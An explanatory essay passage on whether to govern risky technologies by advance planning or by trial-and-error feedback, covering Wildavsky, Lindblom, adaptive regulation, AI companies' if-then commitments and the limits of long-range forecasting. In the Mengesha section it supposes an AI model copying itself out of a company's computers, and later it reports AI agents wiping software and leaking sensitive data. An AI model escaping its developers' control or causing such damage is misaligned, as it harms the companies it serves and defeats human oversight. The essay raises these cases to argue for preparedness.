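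- The rule of sacrifice is that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A market can adapt because individual firms go bankrupt, and a state that rescues every large firm weakens it.

Wildavsky had already applied these ideas to a real accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days, he wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people who would permit nothing without a guarantee against mistakes could never do anything new, and that the steam engine would not have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people used the early ones.

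Wildavsky recommended guarding against the most likely and most dangerous failures rather than leaving everything to luck. He also recommended using several sources of energy, so that a country could manage if one fell short, and would have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the industry. Resilience of this kind costs money. In *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article, he and his son Adam explain that it depends on a large stock of wealth, knowledge, organisation and communications that people can use to deal with whatever problem comes up.

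Wealth is central to this argument because richer people tend to live longer, so safety rules that slow economic growth could cause more deaths than they prevent. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. They also report that American deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from about 184 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 22 in 2003.

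The long-term trend is undeniable, but risk-taking is not its only cause. Short pointed out that governments helped lower death rates by monitoring public health and looking for hazards before most people knew about them. Katzman (1988), in a sympathetic review of *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, noted that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. In a country that is already rich, how people live may affect lifespan more than a little extra income. An overall benefit to society also may not reassure people whose lives are at risk from someone else's experiment, and Short objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society without much concern for who received them.

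### When Wildavsky would plan

Wildavsky thought anticipation was better only if people knew what would go wrong, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention was needed, and then actually carried it out. By Short's account, he preferred resilience even when people could predict a danger but did not know what to do about it, or had a remedy but could not predict the danger. The Y2K bug met the conditions for anticipation unusually well, because programmers knew what might fail, on what date, and how to fix it. Nobody could claim to know these things about an assembler or a superintelligence.

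A planner would answer that these conditions are strict because Wildavsky assumed people could recover from a failure. He wrote that people who fail to anticipate a danger can always resort to resilience, but they can't do so after an unrecoverable failure. His rule of sacrifice has the same gap, since it concerns the failure of parts, not the loss of the whole system.

Wildavsky had seen this problem. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation in which institutions were so distrusted, or the world seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Society would then "need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". That is very close to Bostrom's argument. The disagreement is over how often such situations arise, and whether planners who think they see one know enough to make it better.

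Advocates of feedback also disagree about the courts. Hanson counts on liability, but Wildavsky thought American courts had made it too strict. He argued that as judges began to hold companies liable without proof of negligence, doctors ordered needless tests and firms kept useful products off the market, much as they might under heavy regulation. Katzman found this view surprising in an advocate of resilience. He pointed out that compensation spreads the cost of accidents and may make people readier to accept a new technology.

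### Small steps

Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, had reached a similar conclusion by studying how officials make decisions. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The thorough method would be to rank everything society values, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including abolishing markets, and work out which one achieved the most. The other method would be to aim at something simple, such as keeping prices level, and ignore most of the rest.

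Lindblom thought real officials could manage only the second method. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a teaching text, explains that officials usually compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. This saves them a great deal of analysis. If a small change in policy on a new technology turns out badly, people also have a better chance of seeing what caused the trouble and undoing it.

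*Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, a later assessment of Lindblom's work, found that evidence about the limits of human reasoning, and about conflicts over what policy should achieve, had strengthened his criticism of comprehensive planning since 1959. The record of his alternative, changing policy in small steps, was more mixed. One difficulty is that small steps work best when the thing being regulated also changes in small steps. Officials who adjusted the rules slightly each year could fall far behind an AI industry that changed radically within two years.

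### How institutions change a technology

Lindblom described officials who start from existing policy. Brown and Duguid looked at everyone else who influences a technology, and argued that society and technology shape each other as they develop. This is why people who predict the future by extrapolating from today's machines are so often wrong.

Their best example is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s its supporters and critics both thought it was unstoppable. No central planner arranged the reaction that followed. European campaigners obstructed it through politics, regulation and the law, Indian protesters attacked companies that sold the seeds, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Farmers pulled up crops for fear that nobody would buy them.

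The episode is good evidence that the public can stop a powerful industry, but weaker evidence that it stops the right things, since one supporter complained that almost all the potential benefits had been lost. The makers of the food also needed willing customers, but someone who wanted to release a weapon would not.

Brown and Duguid also argued that people could contain the first self-copying machines. An organism's ability to spread depends on its surroundings. An Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquariums spread along the French coast because conditions suited it and nothing there ate it. The first artificial replicators would be fragile and need carefully controlled conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions, much as public health officials fight disease through sanitation. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can also organise against a threat. For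 example, they distribute remedies for computer viruses over the same networks that spread the viruses quickly.

This makes a replicator less likely to escape by accident and overrun the world at the first attempt. It helps less against people who set out to build a tougher one.

Brown and Duguid drew on the political scientist Robert Putnam when they called for new institutions. Putnam described how Americans responded to the cars, telephones, factories and crowded cities of around 1900 by founding the American Red Cross, the NAACP and many other organisations, and by passing laws against monopolies. Nuclear power likewise led to new agencies for weapons and waste. Brown and Duguid thought that slow institutions could even be useful, because delay can slow a technology down. But each of these responses came after the technology had begun to change people's lives, and planners worry about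 that delay.

### The harm that plans can do

Advocates of feedback think planning is itself dangerous, partly because it blocks benefits. In 2003 San Francisco adopted a version of the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty would not be a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky objected that its supporters ignored any damage to health from the precautions themselves. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators study the risks of going too fast and largely neglect those of going too slowly. Patients injured by an approved drug can sue, but those who die because a drug came too late may never learn that it could have saved them.

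Planners can accept all of this and still reply that a government can later approve a drug it wrongly delayed, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That is a good reply where extinction is a real possibility. It doesn't justify delaying everything, because the deaths of people who were waiting are irreversible too. When Bostrom advised against laser uranium enrichment, he at least made the comparison that the Wildavskys demanded, by weighing slightly cheaper energy against an easier route to a bomb.

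A second charge is that safety rules protect large companies. Wildavsky wrote that the number of things that might go wrong is endless, and that guarding against all of them costs so much that small firms can't compete. Innovation then slows, and a few big organisations end up managing most of the risk. Accidents may become rarer, but he thought the unforeseen ones would be worse. Large organisations would all respond the same way, probably late, and would already have spent the money they needed to recover.

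Wildavsky offered no measurements for this, although the first step is plausible wherever every firm must pay for the same licence or test. A planner can reply that rules need not apply to everyone. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small firms could afford even without the bill.

The most serious charge against planning is that it concentrates power. Wildavsky called the lavish use of resources to prevent future risks "a power grab of the present at the expense of the future", because later generations would inherit only the technologies their ancestors had allowed and would have less wealth to develop others. Bostrom also worried about future people, who can't vote for prevention today, but he reached the opposite conclusion. Both have a point, but later generations can repeal a bad rule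 as long as they exist and the rule has not made somebody too powerful to remove.

Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerated threats from technology might persuade people to give up civil liberties. As a precedent, they cited the economist Thomas Malthus, who calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population actually grew about sixfold and food kept pace, but his forecast had already helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain.

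Bostrom's plan for universal surveillance shows that it is reasonable to fear that planning could concentrate power. Planners reply that power can also concentrate without a plan. If one company or country won a race to build very advanced AI, it might have no competitor able to restrain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want rivals to agree, before anyone wins, to share the benefits. This argument supports setting early limits on what a winner may do, but not giving planners similar power.

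Several of these criticisms came up in the argument over SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, criticised the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. Citing Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, AEI recommended open-source AI, which anyone may download and change, because it lets parts of the system take risks from which the whole can learn. A planner would object that the risk may not stay in one part. A developer can't recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, the way Merck could take Vioxx off the market. But those people can also find the model's flaws and build defences, so the outcome depends partly on whether they work faster than anyone trying to misuse it.

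## Positions that combine planning and feedback

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin agrees that a society is safer when many people are free to look for its mistakes, but wants far more thinking ahead than Wildavsky did. In a talk published as the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *CReST Bold Ideas Seminar* (2013), he named anticipation, resilience and accountability as three tools that have helped modern people deal with change.

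Brin uses "anticipation" to mean imagining a range of things that could go wrong in order to avoid some of them. He doesn't expect accurate forecasts. Christine reported in *David Brin on nanotechnology ethics*, a post for the Foresight Institute, that he thinks people who look ahead will "only reduce — never eliminate" the number of snakepits in their path.

Resilience is meant for the dangers that planning misses. In slides on terrorism hosted by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Brin listed better intelligence and protection for weak targets as ways to prevent attacks. He then added a more general remedy, a public so resilient that no single attack would be worth carrying out. He called this the "UA93 Effect", after United Airlines Flight 93, which was hijacked on 11 September 2001. Airlines had long taught crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to land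 and negotiate. The passengers learned by phone that other hijacked planes had hit buildings, worked out within about half an hour that the old advice no longer applied, and fought their hijackers. Everyone aboard died, but the plane never reached its target.

Accountability deals with the errors that people in charge would rather not see. In a Gizmodo article, Brin observed that the disasters in Michael Crichton's novels happen because somebody rushes an invention in secret, away from critics. He would use laws mainly to keep competition fair and information open, and worries that laws limiting risk end up banning useful technology. Brin (2026) applies the same idea to AI. He wants AI systems to compete and hold one another accountable, as lawyers, businesses and scientists do.

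Brin also thinks that a warning can work by rousing critics. *The Odd Way We Design Our Destiny* suggests that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was a "self-preventing prophecy" because it frightened millions of readers into resisting the future it described. Brown and Duguid thought Joy's article might help in the same way. But a successful warning and a false alarm look alike afterwards, because the disaster doesn't happen in either case.

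Brin's three tools support one another, but he doesn't say how much effort each should get, or which dangers are serious enough to justify an outright ban. He accepts that people can't risk many mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide which ones they must avoid entirely.

### Strict first, relaxed later

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, political scientists who had studied under Lindblom at Yale, divided the work between planning and feedback more exactly. They wanted to know why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), they report that they first assumed regulators had done their job badly and were surprised by how sensible the regulators' methods were.

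They accepted their teacher's case for trial and error but, like Bostrom after them, worried about errors too large or lasting to undo. Evidence can also come late. It took about twenty-five years to build a persuasive case against the insecticide DDT, and more than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use, too many for anyone to monitor them all.

From five case studies they drew five strategies:

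- Put protections in place early to limit the worst damage.
- Where the danger is uncertain, assume it is worse than it probably is.
- Test for harm deliberately, without waiting for experience to reveal it.
- Set priorities, because there are too many risks to study equally.
- Learn from errors and change the rules.

Regulators of genetic engineering came closest to using all five. When biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another in the 1970s, many people feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment. For the rest, it required laboratories to use physical barriers, as well as biological ones that made an escaped microbe unlikely to establish itself. As harmless experiments accumulated, the agency allowed more of them with less containment. It eventually dropped all the prohibitions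 and most of the containment requirements.

The biologists put containment in place first, which made the risks of later trial and error acceptable. Drexler had the same idea for his sealed laboratory, but the biologists could test their barriers with real microbes.

Nuclear regulators started from a similar position. They assumed that people would make errors in designing and running reactors, so they required wide safety margins, backup systems and a structure to contain any radiation. These precautions largely worked at Three Mile Island, where the average dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive from natural sources in a year. Yet nuclear rules grew tighter over time, while those for genetic engineering grew looser. Morone and Woodhouse attribute this difference to the risks of gene splicing being easier to contain and test.

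This seems right, and it shows that the method applies only to hazards that people can contain while they study them. A self-copying machine might qualify if its enclosure were secure enough. An AI system is harder to contain because much of its value comes from connecting it to other computers and letting people use it.

The book also can't show how often the same strategies fail, because it was written to explain a run of successes. It acknowledges that luck played a part and that some harm might not have appeared yet. It leaves out military technology and deliberate attacks, which worry many planners most.

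Their least reassuring case was global warming. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that the evidence justified more monitoring but no immediate action to curb fossil fuels. Morone and Woodhouse pointed out that the climate might respond to past emissions only after a long delay, so action taken once the warming was obvious could come too late. They thought more research would help, but that it could not settle when to act, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. The genetic engineering case involved the same judgement, though less obviously, since someone had to decide how strict the first rules should be and how many safe experiments were enough to relax them.

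### Feedback before there is a product

Guston and Sarewitz cited Morone and Woodhouse's work as "sophisticated trial-and-error" and wanted the learning to begin earlier, while scientists were still choosing what to study. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on the effects of new technologies from 1974 to 1995. Guston and Sarewitz objected that such bodies worked far from the laboratory and usually began an assessment only when a politician asked for one. They proposed that social scientists work alongside the researchers from the start.

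In a 2002 article, Guston and his co-author said that technology's path through society was too unpredictable for "anticipatory governance". Guston later adopted the phrase for his own approach, but with a different meaning. It now refers to a school of policy that builds the capacity to notice and shape a technology early, without claiming to predict its future. *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), from the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, lists activities such as training scholars, holding public dialogues and working with laboratories to make researchers more reflective about their work.

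The approach has three main parts, which its supporters call foresight, engagement and integration. Guston and Sarewitz show how they fit together using the example of a crystal with tiny pores. Chemists hoped to shape the pores to trap particular pollutants, and might one day release the crystals into dirty air to clean it.

1. Social scientists visit the laboratory, interview the chemists and write a scenario about how people might use the crystals (foresight).
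2. The chemists discuss it with members of the public, who may well ask what happens when somebody breathes the crystals in. Together they develop different scenarios (engagement).
3. Back in the laboratory, the chemists talk these over with colleagues and perhaps choose a different research question. The social scientists use interviews and diaries to record whether they do (integration).

Other researchers would meanwhile study comparable past technologies, map which laboratories were doing what, and track public opinion. Guston and Sarewitz's central claim, which they presented as a hypothesis to test, was that these conversations would lead scientists to make better choices.

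The method could provide feedback years earlier, but only on an idea. A public panel can tell chemists that people will object to inhaling crystals, but not whether the crystals damage lungs. Guston and Sarewitz also recognised that nanotechnology was already too large and varied for one assessment, and that the public rarely takes an interest before a product reaches the market.

The scheme also does not specify what should happen if the conversations raise a serious alarm and the scientists continue their work. Planners and advocates of feedback could both support the scheme and still disagree about whether to stop the research.

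### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that imagining the future is a good way to prepare for it, because being able to predict something is different from being ready for it. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he describes physics students who had to drop a ball onto a marked spot while running across a basketball court. They knew the law of inertia, but many let go directly above the spot and missed.

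He also argues that people who concentrate on the future may overlook the present. Fracking, an old idea for getting oil and gas out of rock, "crept up, stealthily" on energy policy experts while they were studying what the newest science might bring.

Nordmann accepts preparing for accidents that could happen in the world as it is. Firefighters can train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear plant, for example, because similar accidents have happened before. But he objects to planning for a world transformed by inventions that don't exist, such as a machine that reads minds. He argues that by the time people had built one and grown used to it, their ideas about privacy would have changed, and we can't judge on their behalf. He would rather people studied how earlier technologies turned out, watched what is happening now, and treated visions of the future as proposals to like or dislike.

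Guston, whom Nordmann quotes, answers that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Other defenders of anticipatory governance say that Nordmann is attacking forecasting, which they reject. They write several scenarios to expose hidden assumptions and remind people that they have a choice. Nordmann also approves of imagining alternative worlds, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

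I think the reply answers the charge of false prediction better than the charge of distraction, since people writing scenarios have less time to watch the gas industry. But one example doesn't show that scenario-writing was the reason experts missed fracking. Nordmann's distinction is also less stable than he suggests. He called mind-reading "decidedly not a feature of our world". In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans and a language model to recover the gist of stories that volunteers were listening to. The volunteers had to cooperate for many hours, so this was a long way from reading a stranger's thoughts, but mind-reading had become something a privacy lawyer could reasonably study. Waiting for this kind of precedent is sensible with brain scanners but would be a poor rule for a machine whose first version might do irreparable harm.

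### Rules with a revision date

Under adaptive regulation, legislators or regulators write rules that include scheduled reviews and triggers for revision as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a September 2026 essay from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, recommends this as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing.

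An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow driverless taxis.

1. **An initial rule.** The city licenses 500 taxis, which together drive 25 million miles a year.
2. **Monitoring.** The operator must report every crash that injures someone. If human drivers have one such crash per million miles, an equally safe fleet will have about 25 a year.
3. **A trigger.** If there are more than 35 in a year, the city must reconsider the licence at once. An equally safe fleet would pass that number by bad luck in only about 2 percent of years. A fleet twice as dangerous would almost always pass it, typically after about nine months.
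4. **A scheduled revision.** After three years the city reviews the rule whatever has happened, and may license more taxis or drop requirements that proved useless.

The scheduled revision matters because a trigger responds only to harms that somebody thought to measure. A trigger based on injuries, for example, would miss driverless taxis that injured nobody but blocked ambulances. The scheduled revision also makes the city reconsider rules that are too strict, which seldom cause an incident that draws attention to them.

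Rare harms are much harder to measure this way. Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles. An equally safe fleet would then kill someone about once every four years, and a fleet twice as deadly about once every two. Even after twenty years, the city would expect only about five deaths from the first fleet and ten from the second. A catastrophe that can happen only once would have no rate to measure.

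The essay treats extreme outcomes separately for this reason. It advises regulators to specify the worst possible outcomes and use scenarios to imagine them in advance. It also warns that companies and the public may evade a rule or turn against it, so regulators should help people cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

Under a combined approach, regulators would learn about ordinary risks from experience and plan in advance for extreme ones. This division is reasonable, and it probably settles most of the argument about driverless taxis. For AI or assemblers, people would first have to agree on which risks are extreme. Joy would have counted a runaway replicator as extreme, while Brown and Duguid expected many chances to stop one along the way.

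### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried to design triggers that prompt action before anyone gets hurt. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will apply a safeguard it has already chosen, or hold the model back until it can.

The company starts by naming a danger, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It decides what level of ability would be worrying, how to test for it, what protection that level would require and who will make the decision. It tests each new model during development and keeps monitoring it after release. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes three versions of this approach. Anthropic assigns AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has thresholds for High and Critical risk, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels.

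Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away and someone who expects it next year can accept the same commitment, because the demanding part applies only once the dangerous ability appears. The commitment also partly addresses Hanson's complaint about working too early, since engineers run the tests on a model that already exists.

However, a test may not give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "level 3" protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people to make weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have released the model with weaker protections on the same test results. Much of the original disagreement about whether to wait for evidence therefore becomes a disagreement about how to word the threshold.

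The companies also write the thresholds themselves while competing with other developers. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would allow it to lower a required safeguard if another developer had passed the same threshold without one. That may be realistic, since one company's restraint achieves less when the dangerous ability is available elsewhere, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone's commitments.

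### When prevention fails

Mengesha's main criticism is that these frameworks rest on the assumption that prevention will succeed. They cover in detail when to restrict a model but give little guidance on what to do after a serious failure. He argues that even prevention that works 99 percent of the time won't contain every danger. If safeguards have a 99 percent chance of preventing each of a hundred independent potential serious accidents, the chance that they prevent all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

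Some failures would also fall between the categories that companies use. Mengesha imagines a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to make itself more capable. Its escape would not be an obvious catastrophe, and the company, the government and the firms whose computers it was running on might be discussing for the first time how to respond.

Other fields have prepared for this kind of confusion. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

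Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for AI. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and other vital systems, and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and use drills and real incidents to update the scenarios. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if a trigger in its plan occurred and it did nothing.

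Mengesha has a good reason for wanting the plans to be public. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers don't know their threshold either. Mengesha hopes that if each developer can see how the others intend to respond, they can coordinate without first agreeing on how likely disaster is.

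The registry would probably help with failures that leave time for a response. It would also limit companies' choices somewhat, so Mengesha expects them to resist the triggers. Badly set triggers could do harm, since false alarms would create pressure to relax the rules and missed alarms would let damage build up unnoticed. He still thinks prevention deserves priority where extinction is possible, so he adds feedback to the planners' case without disputing their central argument.

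### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put resilience first. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. After a capable model is invented, someone must still build useful products with it, and organisations must change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric power, partly because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In risky uses, such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

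If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will see most problems while they are still manageable. They would therefore put much of the protection outside the model. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations because they think the limits would be hard to enforce, and that relying on a few companies would leave society more fragile if one of them failed.

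They want governments to prepare for harm rather than simply wait for it, by requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening defences and funding research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. This planning is meant to help people cope with many kinds of failure, and they leave the details to be worked out as AI comes into use.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, supports part of this with an argument from self-interest. Jackson expects frequent accidents as companies connect AI agents to systems that are already complicated. Agents have wiped companies' software and leaked sensitive information. He reasons that such damage reduces what a country gains from AI, so a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake an early leader. This gives firms and governments a reason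 to invest in resilience even if they care mainly about winning.

Jackson also cites evidence that adoption may be outpacing control. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, almost a quarter of the companies said they were using AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Deloitte surveyed companies that already used AI, so the figures are weak evidence about the economy as a whole. Still, they are a reason not to assume that organisations will wait until they know how to use a technology safely.

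The case for putting resilience first depends heavily on that pace. Jackson confines his argument to futures between great abundance and extinction, where a country can measure its losses and continue. Narayanan and Kapoor claim more broadly that even very capable AI will remain controllable, and they think drastic restrictions would probably do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A planner could accept all the reporting, research and stronger defences they propose and still want to know what evidence would persuade Narayanan and Kapoor that AI was no longer normal, and whether that evidence would arrive before an unrecoverable failure.

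## How far ahead technology can be foreseen

People have to forecast whether such evidence would arrive in time. Even if they correctly predict that a capability is possible, they may misjudge when it will come, what harm it will do, or what anyone could usefully do about it beforehand.

Different plans need different parts of the forecast to be right. Drexler's sealed laboratory made sense if assemblers were possible and dangerous, and its design didn't depend on whether they would arrive in 1996 or 2036. Governments that want a treaty need at least a rough date because negotiations take years, and people who prefer to wait need one because they are counting on having time to respond. Every plan also needs a correct prediction that its chosen action will work.

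### What studies of forecasters can show

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years testing how well experts predict events. He collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who chose from fixed answers to questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

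Some experts had modest skill at forecasting. They drew on many kinds of evidence and often said "maybe". Those who explained everything with one big idea were more confident and did worse than chance. Formal statistical models beat both groups.

This study doesn't show that nobody can see more than about five years ahead, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, pointed out that when Tetlock published his results in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due. The "long-term" ones mostly covered three to five years. Accuracy did fall over that period, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim. The questions were also about topics such as elections, borders and economic growth, not inventions.

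In 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published results for forecasts of events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. How far ahead people can forecast seems to depend on the subject.

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for old forecasts to score and paid researchers to do a new study, but learned little from either. Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 somebody predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to judge (it reached about 370). Even for precise forecasts, the records needed to check them were sometimes missing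 or contradictory.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their results hard to judge. Being right half the time is good for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure, but bad for someone who claimed to be 90 percent sure. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, so a forecaster could look skilful by making easy predictions. Often nobody had planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. When one method seemed to beat another, researchers could rarely tell why, or whether it would work on other questions.

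Muehlhauser found that without good data, people argue about long-range forecasting by anecdote. Believers list predictions that came true, and doubters list ones that failed. The famous cases therefore can't show how often forecasters are wrong, but they are useful for seeing which part of a forecast went wrong and why.

### The atomic house

Doubters often cite a 1940 prediction by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, that uranium-235 would soon heat and light every home. He thought a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive the family car, although most families would prefer to use their nuclear rocket. JF Ptak Science Books (2015), a bookseller's history blog, notes that he expected the fuel to be too cheap to charge for. He also predicted that class, cities and nations would disappear. According to Brown and Duguid, Langer admitted that nobody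 had worked any of this out, but thought that only "difficulties of detail" remained.

In October 1939, nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction, and many physicists doubted that anyone would. Two of them, Richard Roberts and J. B. H. Kuper, said in a *New York Times* column that there was "no evidence of any kind that such a reaction will really occur". They added that replacing America's coal with uranium would increase the demand for uranium by 15,000 percent. Atomic Insights' *Myth Buster* reprints the column. In July 1940, Copperud (1940) reported in *Is Atomic Energy Nearer?*, an article in *Scientific American*, that physicists were playing down the more fabulous claims. According to the chapter *Statement Of The Problem* in the American government's official history of the bomb project, many scientists instinctively felt that atomic power might never come.

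Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a chain reaction in December 1942, and less than three years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Langer had been closer to the truth than the doubters about whether people could release the energy in uranium, but he was very wrong about how they would use it. Brown and Duguid blame him for looking only at the technology and ignoring military priorities, costs, protesters, regulators and the owners of gas and coal. That is fair, but he also got the engineering wrong, because the shielding needed to protect a car's passengers from its reactor would weigh many tonnes. He worried about uranium reaching "eccentrics and criminals", but a government was the first to use it as a weapon.

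In March 1939 Fermi made a much plainer and more useful forecast. He told the US Navy that uranium might yield either a controlled reaction or an explosive, and that the data were still too thin to tell. This gave officials enough reason to pay for experiments, and a prediction of how families would travel in 1970 would not have helped them.

### Could an assembler work?

Drexler hoped to plan around this simpler kind of forecast, which predicts what is possible but not when it will arrive. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, disputed even Drexler's claims about what was possible.

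In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley made two objections to a machine that builds things atom by atom. The first was that about five to fifteen nearby atoms move together when a chemical bond forms, and the machine would have to control them all. It would need many tiny arms, which would be made of atoms and would not fit in such a small space. He called this the problem of "fat fingers". His second objection was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it and stay attached.

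Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none, yet they assemble molecules reliably. His machine would only position the molecules and leave the bonding to ordinary chemistry.

In an exchange with Drexler printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley changed his argument. He asked whether an assembler that worked like an enzyme would need water, as enzymes do. If so, he argued, it could never make steel or silicon crystals. If not, he asked what chemistry it would use. Drexler answered that machines could position molecules in a dry environment so that they met only where the design required. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the desired reaction. He also accused Drexler of scaring children with stories of runaway robots.

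Smalley's objection about fingers was a poor argument against Drexler's actual design, but his question about water was much better. A ribosome shows that a programmable molecular machine can make proteins in a wet cell, not that one can make a computer in a vacuum. In 1999 two researchers at Cornell provided some evidence that mechanical positioning works. They used the tip of a microscope to bond a single molecule of carbon monoxide to an iron atom, but they did it near absolute zero, one molecule at a time. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could make, how fast, or with how many errors.

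Twenty years after Drexler's book, the part of his forecast that he considered most dependable was still in dispute. Theory alone had not settled it, and hardly anyone was doing the experiments that might. But nobody has shown that the laws of nature forbid an assembler, so a planner could reasonably keep it on a list of things to watch.

The forecasts of when it would arrive are no more helpful. Joy's twenty-year forecast expired in 2020. Drexler's range of ten to fifty years can't be proved wrong before 2036, but it was too wide to help much in deciding when to start preparing.

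### Hanson's century

Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake with AI. In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had thought about it more carefully than most. He noted that impressive demonstrations had also made people excited about AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s, and he saw no sign that the latest boom was different. He expected progress to come mostly in small steps, with few large jumps. Citations suggest that most progress in every academic field comes from many modest papers, and the same seems true of innovations such as better locomotives. He thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump of a familiar size.

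Small steps would show that the goal was distant only if many were left to take. To argue that many were, Hanson relied on experienced researchers, who he said agreed that they were "not close". AI researchers who were surveyed typically gave dates forty or fifty years away, and he thought even those were too early. When the question was instead when most people would lose their jobs to machines, respondents gave dates about twice as far away, so he suspected that people were answering carelessly.

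Seven years later, AI systems do things that most researchers had expected to take decades. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

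Hanson was talking about machines able to do almost every job, so none of this strictly refutes him. Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output so far, and most forecasters had correctly expected none. But few people who follow the field would now say that human-level AI is a century away.

Hanson's estimate of the remaining distance was wrong. His view that progress comes in small steps has held up better, because a forecaster who had simply extended the trend since 2024 would have done fairly well. But the steps came very quickly, and anyone who counts on gradual progress to provide a warning could get only a year or two.

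### A tournament on existential risk

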